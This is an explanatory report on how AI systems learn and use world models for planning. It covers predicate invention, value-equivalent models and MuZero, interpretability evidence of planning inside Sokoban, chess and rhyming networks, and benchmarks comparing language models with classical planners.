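Kumar and colleagues gave their robot a suitable list of facts to choose from. In *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (Silver, Chitnis and colleagues, 2022), the robot starts with only the *predicates*, or types of fact, that it needs to state its goals, such as one block being on another. A predicate such as "holding" becomes a particular fact when one fills in the objects. The robot has to invent the other predicates it needs from measurements such as positions.

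The ideal set of predicates would minimise the average time the robot takes to plan. Measuring this directly would take too long, because every candidate set would require training new neural networks. Silver and colleagues therefore estimate the time. For each training task, they run only the outline planner and calculate how likely each outline is to work by comparing its length with that of the demonstration:

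P(outline works) ≈ (1 − ε) × ε^|difference in length|, with ε = 0.00001

If the parcel robot had no fact for whether the door was locked, it would find an outline with six actions. The demonstration took eight, so the formula gives a probability of about one in ten billion. The low probability makes sense because a competent demonstrator would have used the shorter plan if it worked.

The program begins with the goal predicates and repeatedly adds whichever of 200 candidates reduces the estimated time most. In a block-stacking example, it first plans to stack blocks without picking them up. It then adds a predicate that amounts to "holding", but its plans still include picking up a block with another on top of it. Adding "nothing above" fixes this, and adding "hand empty" stops it from planning to hold two blocks at once.

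With the predicates it invented, the robot solved 97 to 100 per cent of the test problems across four domains, about as many as with predicates designed by people. With only the goal predicates, it solved 40 per cent in one domain, 3 per cent in another and none in the other two. In the simplest domain, it planned over seven times faster than with the human-designed predicates. It had invented a predicate for blocks that are not on any target, and so avoided moving blocks already in the right place.

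Silver and colleagues also tried choosing predicates by how well they predicted the demonstrations. This selected good predicates but too few. In the block-stacking domain, adding "holding" was enough to predict every transition in the data, so the program did not add "hand empty". The demonstrations presumably contained no attempts to pick up a second block. A model chosen for planning may therefore need to include more than a model chosen for accuracy does.

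### Looking for guarantees

In *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025), a robot starts with working skills, such as picking things up, but without any predicates, action models or practice tasks. It tries sequences of skills and photographs the results. The system uses GPT-5, a *foundation model* (a large neural network trained on broad data), to propose new predicates and judge from the photographs whether they hold.

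The program invents a predicate when the action models predict that a skill should work on two occasions, but it works on only one. If the parcel robot had no facts about lamps, the morning when the door unlocked and the morning when it didn't would be such a pair. GPT-5 would be given both pictures and might suggest "lamp 7 is on". The program could thus find a cause missing from its existing facts, but only if the cause is visible. It also invents a predicate when the models can't distinguish the effects of a success from those of a failure.

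Yang and colleagues want the models to be *sound*, meaning every plan would have the predicted outcome, and *complete*, meaning there is a plan for everything the robot's skills can achieve. They prove that models have both properties if they correctly identify when each skill works and when it has succeeded, leaving aside plans in which an action's effect is ambiguous. They also prove that the error rate shrinks towards zero as the robot collects more data. If the program chooses from a million possible models, their formula implies that about 340 rounds of practice are enough to be 95 per cent sure that the error rate is at most 5 per cent. This error rate covers only situations like those the robot practised, and the result assumes that GPT-5 judges every picture correctly.

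In a simulated kitchen, the program solved 74 per cent of the easy problems and 40 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 81 and 58 per cent for models written by an expert. It also recognised all ten impossible problems by finding no plan for them. That score means little by itself, because a version that explored at random also recognised all ten but solved almost none of the possible problems. On a real robot arm, the program recognised only two-thirds of the impossible problems, so the guarantee of soundness does not hold in practice.

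Kumar and colleagues' learner drops any effect that the demonstrated tasks don't need. SkillWrapper has no tasks to guide it, so it would keep the lamps if switching them were one of the robot's skills, but it still omits a lot. Yang and colleagues observe that most predicates enter the model as preconditions, since an effect usually matters only if another skill depends on it. Spreading peanut butter was an exception. No other skill depended on its result, so the robot could not have represented that result without the second rule.

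### Predicting values instead of states

Neural networks can also learn models that leave things out, but they don't need a list of facts. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from how a planner uses a model. Many planners calculate the value of a state from the reward for the next action and the values of the states it may lead to. For a policy π and a function v that gives each state a value, the calculation is

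T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

where A is the action that π chooses, S′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor below 1. Replacing the true world by a model gives the same calculation with a different result, T̃_π v. The model is *value equivalent* to the world for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if

T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

Suppose the parcel robot loses one point per action until it delivers the parcel, and γ is 0.9. The robot switches lamp 3 in a state with a value of −4. Switching it doesn't bring the parcel any closer to delivery, so the value of the next state is also −4. The calculated value of the action is −1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −4.6, whether or not the model predicts that the lamp changes. As long as no value depends on the lamps, a model without lamps is as good for planning as a perfect one.

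Grimm and colleagues prove that when a network is too small to represent the whole world, training it for accuracy can spread its errors over everything, even if a model of the same size could avoid all errors that affect the values. In their experiments with small navigation and control tasks, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained for accuracy. The advantage was greatest when the models had little capacity.

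### MuZero

Grimm and colleagues suggest that this principle explains the success of several earlier programs, including MuZero, which DeepMind developed to play board and video games. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, describe its model as three functions:

- The first turns the observations so far into a hidden state, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning.
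- The second takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The third takes a hidden state and predicts its value and a good policy there.

MuZero chooses actions by *Monte Carlo tree search*. It repeatedly extends a tree of possible futures by one action, favouring actions that look promising or that it has rarely tried. During training, it compares its predictions for several steps ahead with what happened and what the search found:

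loss = Σ over steps (reward error + value error + policy error)

MuZero's loss does not penalise errors in predicting observations. In the parcel world, two states that differ only in lamp 3 lead to the same rewards, so MuZero could use the same hidden state for both. If the lock depended on lamp 7, the hidden state would have to include that lamp, because the lamp would affect how soon the robot could deliver the parcel.

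Hamrick and colleagues removed parts of MuZero's planning to see what each contributed. They used eight tasks, including video games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a small board. Scores are scaled so that an untrained policy gets 0 and the complete program gets 100. The table gives the median score across tasks.

| Use of deep search | Score |
|---|---|
| None (looks one step ahead in training) | 46.7 |
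| To set the targets that the policy learns from | 68.5 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both purposes | 90.3 |
| For both purposes and to choose actions in the test | 100 |

Most of the benefit came from planning during training. After training, the policy alone performed nearly as well as the complete program in most tasks, much like a universal plan that stores the results of earlier planning. The exceptions were Go and swinging up a jointed arm. Training with a search only two steps deep gave reasonable results, even in Go and Sokoban. Hamrick and colleagues think this suggests that many popular tests don't require much planning.

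More planning during the test sometimes lowered scores. With 625 simulated futures per move, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number, possibly because the model's errors built up. But replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator typically added only about two points. When MuZero used breadth-first search, its performance collapsed even with the simulator. This search considers actions that the policy would rarely choose, and MuZero's value estimates were poor for the states those actions led to. A planner that relies on value estimates can therefore fail even if its model is perfect.

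Hamrick and colleagues also trained a version of MuZero to reconstruct its observations. Its model was slightly more accurate, but the overall pattern of results was the same. These tasks apparently didn't require the details that MuZero leaves out. But the agents mostly faced the tasks they had trained for. In the one test with unfamiliar mazes, planning helped a little, but even agents that planned with the simulator did much worse than agents trained on those mazes.

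### When the customer wants a light on

Suppose the customer now has the parcel and wants room C lit, which requires lamp 7. The robot's model without lamps was perfect for fetching the parcel, but it has no fact that can express the new goal and no action that would achieve it.

A value-equivalent model fails in a less obvious way. With the same reward as before, the value is 0 if the lamp is on and −1 if it is off, because one more action would finish the task. Switching on the lamp is worth −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1. If the model predicts that the lamp stays off, the calculated value is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9, the same as for every other action, so the robot has no reason to choose the switch.

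Efficiency for a few goals therefore comes at the expense of readiness for many. Grimm and colleagues' theory describes the trade-off more generally. As one adds policies and functions, fewer models remain value equivalent, until only the true one is left. For k independent functions, and policies that between them cover all 17 actions, a model of the parcel world without lamps, which has 54 states, can differ from the truth in at most

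54 × (54 × 17 − 17k)

independent ways. This falls to zero when k reaches 54, the number of states. The result fits the theorem that an agent competent at enough goals must have an accurate world model.

The trade-off is less severe for a robot that plans with explicit facts. It can store all 37 action models and let relevance analysis remove the lamps whenever a goal doesn't involve them. Planning stays fast, and the robot only needs extra time and data to learn about the lamps. This is harder with a neural model, because the planner can't recover information about the lamps if the model's hidden state doesn't record it.

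An obvious way to prepare for new goals is to train on a range of them. Zhu argues that a generalist agent should learn reusable knowledge about objects and the effects of actions instead of building a separate model for each task. Grimm and colleagues' mathematics implies that the variety of goals matters more than their number, because a value function that is a weighted sum of others already in the set adds no constraint to the model. A hundred ways of rewarding parcel deliveries would still teach the robot nothing about lamps, and a goal about lamp 7 would teach it nothing about lamp 3. The tests by Kumar and colleagues had more objects and longer goals than the demonstrations, so the results show that a selective model can cope with larger versions of familiar tasks, but not that it can cope with new kinds of task.

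Some undirected exploration helps with goals nobody has thought of. If the parcel robot chose at random among its available actions in 10 per cent of 1,000 steps, it would switch each lamp about seven to nine times, which is plenty to learn the effect when the outcome is certain. But this helps only if the robot keeps what it finds. Training for value equivalence on the parcel goal alone does nothing to make a model represent the lamps, however often the robot switches them. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) warns that exploration that seeks out the model's errors may focus on random or irrelevant events, such as a lamp that flickers unpredictably.

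A model can be too narrow even for a single goal. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training data close to the best path for the cart and pole. This helped when data were scarce, but performance fell when the data came only from very close to that path, because the agent couldn't cope once it drifted away. The method also requires knowing the best path in advance.

Finally, an agent can try to notice when its model is inadequate. This is easy for the robot that has no fact for lamp 7, since it can't state the goal. But a neural model produces a prediction in any situation, and the size of its errors may not be a reliable warning. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) compared 256 runs in each of four settings and found that prediction errors were similar whether the planner succeeded or failed. The errors grew as the settings became less like the training data, and for most models even mild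 changes in appearance sharply reduced planning success. Checking whether a situation is unfamiliar may therefore be more useful than waiting for large errors.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) describes a different check, called the plannable range, which can be calculated before the agent acts. The rule was that a planner should succeed at least 95 per cent of the time if the range is positive and at most 30 per cent if it is zero, and this held for seven of eight additional tasks. Eight tasks are too few to show how reliable the measure is, but an agent that found a range of zero could collect more data or ask for help before relying on a bad plan.

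## How can one tell whether a trained network plans?

The nine rules, a complete table and a planner that always finds a shortest plan all make the parcel robot take the same eight actions, so an observer who sees only the deliveries can't tell which one the robot uses. We know that MuZero plans because its designers built the search into the program. But engineers train many networks only to choose the next action or word, and such a network may or may not work out consequences before choosing. The theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't show whether it does, since a policy can contain a world model without planning with it.

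Researchers can test how a network behaves, read what it represents, or change what it represents and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Behavioural tests are the easiest to run but leave the most alternative explanations open.

### When an outcome loses its value

One could run the psychologists' devaluation test on a robot. Suppose the robot has learned to fetch a parcel for a reward, and then finds out, without fetching it again, that the parcel is now worthless. If the robot plans, it should stop fetching the parcel at once, but if it relies on stored values, it will still set out to fetch it.

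The test has to take place before the robot delivers a worthless parcel. If a model-free learner corrects only its last estimate after each step, the first such delivery lowers only the value of putting the parcel down. The next lowers the value of the action before that, and the value of picking up the key starts to fall only on the eighth delivery. A gradual change in behaviour therefore suggests relearning.

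A robot with a table for every goal can pass this test without planning, and an agent that plans can fail it. MuZero, for example, predicts rewards with a network that learned them in training, so it would keep planning for an outcome that had lost its value until further training corrected the prediction. The test is also hard to apply to many networks once training is over and their weights are fixed, because they have no input that could convey the change in value.

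### New goals and extra thinking time

Unfamiliar goals are harder to achieve with stored answers. Suppose a robot has practised only with goals about one object at a time, and is then asked to make sure the parcel is in A and the key is in C. If it finds the nine-action plan on its first attempt, it can't be using a separate rule for each object, because those rules lead to eleven actions. It might still have learned a general rule about leaving things where they belong.

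*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent by changing its environment and giving it tasks with several goals. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with goals that mattered only as steps towards another goal. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. It was also sensitive to the difficulty of the task, which is hard to interpret because even a planner may fail when a problem gets too hard for it.

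Extra time before acting should help an agent that searches, but not one that looks up its answers. Researchers have studied this most closely in DRC, an agent that plays Sokoban. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that DRC's success rate rises by 4.7 per cent if it receives the first view of the puzzle ten times before it has to act. DRC also often pauses for a few steps without being made to.

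This suggests planning but doesn't prove it. A network that mostly passes information between neighbouring squares needs time to register a distant wall, even if it never compares two routes. And an agent that plans may gain nothing from more time. MuZero, for example, scored lower with very long searches.

### What measures of goal-directedness capture

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure of how far an agent's behaviour serves a given goal. It tests how well one can predict the agent's choices by assuming only that the agent pursues that goal with some degree of success. For each possible degree of success, the method takes the most random policy that achieves it. The agent's score depends on how accurately the best of these policies predicts its choices.

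In the simplest case, a robot chooses between two buttons, only one of which helps. The table gives the improvement over random guessing, in bits.

| How often the robot presses the right button | Score |
|---|---|
| Always | 1 |
| 90% of the time | 0.53 |
| Half the time | 0 |
| 10% of the time | 0.53 |

The last robot gets a high score because it is wrong so consistently. The paper suggests one could make the score negative for agents that do worse than chance. It describes the measure as capturing how likely an agent's performance is to be an accident.

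A language model may score low on a task only because the task was too hard. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its capabilities. If tests of a robot's separate skills suggest that it should complete nine deliveries out of ten, but it completes only six, the shortfall counts against its goal-directedness. A clumsy robot that does as well as its skills allow is not penalised. The evaluation used four main tasks to test models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI that were state of the art at the time. Most were not fully goal-directed.

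In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) sought a measure that is easier to compute. They check whether a policy looks nearly optimal for many reward functions that give rewards in only a few situations, and they tested this in toy environments.

None of these measures can distinguish planning from a good rule, because they measure only behaviour. The nine rules and the planner must get the same score in the parcel task, and a planner with a wrong model could score much lower than either.

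### Reading a plan inside a network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a DRC agent. Its puzzles have four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight board. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned from 250 million moves without being given a model of the game.

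Its network has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers, called activations, for every square of the board. Before each move, the network updates all three layers three times. Bush and colleagues call each round of updates a tick.

They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. It need not have a separate world model, as long as it makes the predictions somehow. They guessed that this agent might store a plan as two facts about each square:

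- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does.

Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. To find out whether the network represents them, Bush and colleagues trained *probes*, which are simple classifiers that take activations as their input. For the activations g at one square, a probe calculates a score for each value k,

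score(k) = w_k · g

and picks the value with the highest score. The weights w_k are what the probe learns. With 32 activations and five values, a probe has only 160 of them, so it has little room to work out the agent's route by itself. As a check, Bush and colleagues trained other probes on the picture of the board instead of the activations. These did far worse, so the network must have done most of the work of predicting its own moves.

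When drawn as arrows, the decoded directions usually form connected paths from the boxes to the targets, though sometimes an arrow is missing. The paths change as the network computes. In one example, the agent first plans an obvious route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. In another, it changes which target it plans to move a box to.

Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 puzzles, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded arrows matched the agent's later behaviour better and better. This is what one would expect if the network improves its plan by searching, and it is much more informative about the effect of thinking time than the number of solved puzzles alone.

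### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Anyone who watches the parcel robot enter C can predict that the parcel will soon be in A, so a probe could learn to make the same prediction from the robot's position even if the robot follows fixed rules. To rule this out, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the robot's behaviour changes with it.

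Bush and colleagues did this in specially designed puzzles with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the weights for a suitable direction at the start of the long one:

new g = g + w_k

The researchers tested the interventions on 200 puzzles in which the agent had two possible routes and 200 in which a box did. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the longer route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with the weights of randomly initialised probes.

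| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for the agent's own route are convincing in every layer. The evidence for boxes is weaker in layer 1, especially as random changes sometimes worked too and their results varied a lot between runs. Marking the short route with "never" at every step may just block it, as a wall would, but even that would work only if the network used these representations to choose its moves. In the examples Bush and colleagues give, the arrows elsewhere on the board also change to form a new plan.

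The researchers then examined the network at many points during the first 50 million moves of training. The better the probes could read its plan, the more additional puzzles it solved when given extra time to compute. This is only a correlation, but it links the internal plan to behaviour that people had previously taken as a sign of planning.

### Is it really a search?

Perhaps the network has only learned what good routes look like and represents one internally for the current board. It would then have a plan that guides its actions, but it would not have found that plan by working out the consequences of possible moves. Interventions on a finished plan can't rule this out, because they show how the plan affects the network's actions, not how the network formed it.

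Bush and colleagues compare the process to a parallel *bidirectional search*, because the arrows grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, in several places at once. Searching from both ends can greatly reduce the work. With three options at every step and a goal ten steps away, a forward search may have to consider 3^10 = 59,049 sequences, while two searches that meet in the middle consider 2 × 3^5 = 486. However, Bush and colleagues base the comparison on looking at examples and present it as a resemblance.

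Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of the missing mechanism by examining the weights of another DRC network. They found that 59 of its 96 *channels*, each a grid with one number per square, store parts of the plan. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When they erased what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step, the success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels erased.

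The network builds its plans as follows:

1. It marks the first few squares of possible paths next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Its weights extend each path by one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. It prefers to continue straight ahead and turns mainly when it can't.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a path that leads to a dead end and erase its last few steps, so that another path can take over.
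4. If two paths conflict, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other.

The weights that extend a path to the right encode the fact that pushing a box right moves it one square right, so they are part of a world model, which the network acquired through model-free training. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their explanation by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but with this change it solved a 40-by-40 puzzle, where memorized routes would have been of little help.

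They call the algorithm "planning-like", but it seems to count as planning by this report's definition, because the network uses knowledge of what pushes do to reject routes that won't work before it moves. It does rely on learned preferences, such as going straight, but so do many hand-written planners. It is unclear how general the result is. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar structures in four more networks, and Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man. But DRC's grid of activations matches the grid of the puzzle, and its repeated ticks suit a search. Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

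### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network that suggests moves, with the search switched off. The network plays strongly without the search, although it processes each position only once. Engineers had trained it on the results of searches by an earlier version, so it could simply have learned which moves a search tends to recommend.

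Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker network doesn't. Each has one winning first move, followed by the opponent's reply and the first player's follow-up. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the follow-up before making its first move.

Researchers used *activation patching* to test whether a network plans. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different best move, then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original one. Copying the square where the follow-up move would land reduced the odds of the right first move enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Copying the most important other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, would lower it only to about 37 per cent.

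The network also has a component that carries information from the square of the follow-up back to the square of the first move. Jenner and colleagues blocked this one connection, out of about 1.5 million of its kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was large enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. A probe identified the follow-up with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent in a network with random weights.

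These experiments leave little doubt that the network uses information about its own future moves. They don't show that it searches, because Jenner and colleagues looked at only one line of play in each puzzle. They also chose puzzles that seemed to require looking ahead, so the results may not apply to ordinary positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) presents evidence that the same network processes information about several lines of play and about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how much it does this varies greatly between positions.

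A network that looks ahead doesn't always play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) identified 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer of Leela's network ranks the winning move first but the network's final output is a different move. Most of these puzzles require a sacrifice, and the network usually plays something quieter. The tests by Jenner and colleagues gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was apparently working. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong.

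Anyone judging by the moves alone would have concluded that the network had failed to look ahead. Even when a search is found inside a network, its result may not always decide what the network does.

### Planning a rhyme

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To finish a rhyming couplet, it could write the second line and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the last word first and write towards it.

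Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They used a second network to break the model's activations into *features*, patterns that often stand for a recognisable concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

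The features also affected what the model wrote. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", with the earlier words changed to suit the new ending (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026, *What's the plan?*). In a test with 25 poems, adding the feature for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time (Jacopin, 2026, *Planning or Improvisation?*).

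Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. The model may not always plan, or their method may miss some plans. They say their tools give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they publish are the successes. Their results are therefore good evidence that the model sometimes plans a rhyme, but they don't show how often it does.

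Other researchers have since looked for the same thing in models with public weights. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break. This worked in the largest models of three families. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. The table compares their results with those for other models.

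| Model | Is the coming rhyme detectable at the line break? | Does changing the line break change the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | In about half of the poems | Yes, in 70% of cases |
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Yes, in up to 63% of cases |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters | No sign of it | Hardly ever |

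The Qwen and Llama models show the problem with relying on probes. Information about the rhyme is present at the line break, but the models don't seem to use it there and instead draw on the last word of the first line. In Gemma, five attention heads (components that move information between tokens) carry most of the rhyme information to the line break. The 63 per cent figure comes from only five pairs of poems, so it is uncertain.

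The last row of the table comes from Jacopin, who tried to repeat the Anthropic experiment on small models. When Jacopin added a word's feature at the line break, the word appeared at the beginning of the line instead of the end in 703 of 720 lines. Replacing everything the model represented at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. This is a stronger negative result than failing to find a feature, because it doesn't depend on knowing what a plan looks like. Jacopin thinks the result limits where the original finding applies but doesn't refute it.

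Maar and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion. They steered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters towards new rhymes, and call implicit planning "a universal mechanism". But they steered each model at whichever position worked best, and steering at the last word of the first line was consistently effective. Changing how a model represents that word is much like giving it a different first line, so even a model that improvised instead of planning would end on a different rhyme.

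Their better evidence is that the words before the rhyme prepare for it. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the last word, and had the model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. This shows some preparation, but perhaps not much. Writing "in the" already makes "night" more likely, so the preparation could start only two words before the end.

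Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. Being able to predict the word isn't enough, because a program that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is perfectly predictable and doesn't need to plan.

One study tested Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In a simple task, the model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because the next word will be "accountant". Only the largest model did this reliably. Suppressing its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, so the model was using the later word to choose the earlier one. Strengthening such features also helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in cases they had got wrong.

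In couplets, the larger models could be steered to a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but the words before it didn't make that rhyme any easier to reach. The models mostly wrote the line without preparing its ending, then drew on the first line when they were nearly done. Hanna and Ameisen found a few features that prepare short phrases such as "in the night", which may explain why Maar and colleagues detected some preparation everywhere. "Universal" therefore seems too strong a word for choosing a rhyme a whole line in advance.

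Size alone doesn't explain the differences, because Gemma with 27 billion parameters plans at the line break and Llama with 70 billion apparently doesn't. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, and none of these experiments covers the much more capable models released since. Those models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but such experiments are still needed because a written plan can result from a choice the model has already made. Maar and colleagues point to research in which people nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote explanations that led to it.

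## How well do current language models plan?

A written plan is easy to check, however the model arrived at it. A program called a validator goes through the actions in order, confirms that each one's preconditions hold, updates the state, and finally checks whether the goal has been met. Researchers have tested language models this way for several years, and the results have changed a lot.

In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues published PlanBench, a collection of planning problems for language models. Most models up to 2024 could not reliably solve even its simple problems. They did worst when researchers replaced the names of actions and facts with ones that gave no hint of their meaning. This change does not affect classical planners, which never use the meaning of a name. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six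 models on 600 PlanBench problems about stacking blocks, with the names disguised in this way. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both from 2024, solved none. The newer models solved between 6.2 per cent (GPT-5.2) and 82 per cent (GLM-5), with Claude 4.6 at 60.5 per cent.

### A harder test

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models on much larger problems. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new problems for each, to reduce the risk that a model had seen the answers in training. Problems in Blocksworld, where the task is to stack blocks, had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each problem and no tools, so it couldn't run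 a planner. Any plan that passed the validator counted, however long it was.

Three classical planners ran on the same problems, with half an hour per problem on a single processor core. LAMA combines relaxed plans with landmarks, and the other two, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, had won tracks of the 2023 competition. In the first version of the study, from November 2025, GPT-5 did about as well as LAMA. Corrêa and colleagues have since added newer Gemini models. The table shows how many of the 45 problems in each domain the strongest planner and two of the language models solved.

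| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches for children with allergies) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (collecting samples on a planet) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
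| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total out of 360 | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

LAMA solved 204 problems and DecStar solved 227. OpenAI's older models did far worse than GPT-5. GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 when they used ordinary names and none when they used random ones.

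Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 problems over Scorpion Maidu comes mainly from two domains, Childsnack and Spanner. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would be ahead by 211 to 201. Using the best of the three planners in each domain would solve 253 problems, but that requires knowing in advance which one to pick. Luck also affects the results when a model has only one attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport problems with random names than with ordinary ones, although random names are very unlikely to have helped. The results show that the best models can compete with good planners, but such a small lead is weak evidence that they have overtaken them.

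### Why the domains differ

In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path to a gate with loose nuts, picking up spanners on the way. Each spanner can tighten only one nut, so a worker who arrives with too few is stuck. Under the delete relaxation, one spanner is enough for all the nuts because it never wears out. A planner that relies on this estimate has little reason to pick up more, which may be why LAMA solved only 15 of the 45 problems. A worker who follows the simple rule of picking up every spanner on the way never gets stuck like this. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do particularly well in domains with such repetitive patterns.

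A simple rule is also enough to solve Miconic, since the lift can carry the passengers one at a time. All three planners solved every problem, but Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on nine, probably because the plans are so long. LAMA's longest plan for these problems has 1,438 actions, and a model has to write out every action without a mistake that invalidates the plan. If mistakes are independent, a model can make only about one mistake per 2,000 actions to have an even chance of completing a plan that long. GPT-5 produced a valid Miconic plan of 1,729 actions, far longer than any earlier model in the series could have managed.

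The models also use far more computation than the planners, which often need only seconds on one core. DeepSeek-R1, another model in the study, needs over 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models use orders of magnitude more energy. This is a good reason for a company that already has its problem written in PDDL to use a planner.

Another reason is reliability. If the action models are right, a sound classical planner returns only plans that work, and one that searches exhaustively can prove that no plan exists. A language model guarantees neither. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and without a validator its user couldn't tell which of its plans would work.

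### Recognising a disguised problem

When the names in the problems were replaced with random ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer problems and GPT-5 solved 53 fewer, so both models make some use of what the names mean. But random names don't prevent a model from remembering a domain. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone. For example, it recognised Sokoban from the grid of squares and the rules for pushing. It never identified the other four domains.

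Recognising the domains does not seem to explain the model's success. With random names, its total fell by seven problems both in the four domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the other four (from 141 to 134). However, all eight domains were public before Google trained the model, and it could have drawn on something it learned about Miconic without naming Miconic in its reasoning. Unpublished domains would be a better test.

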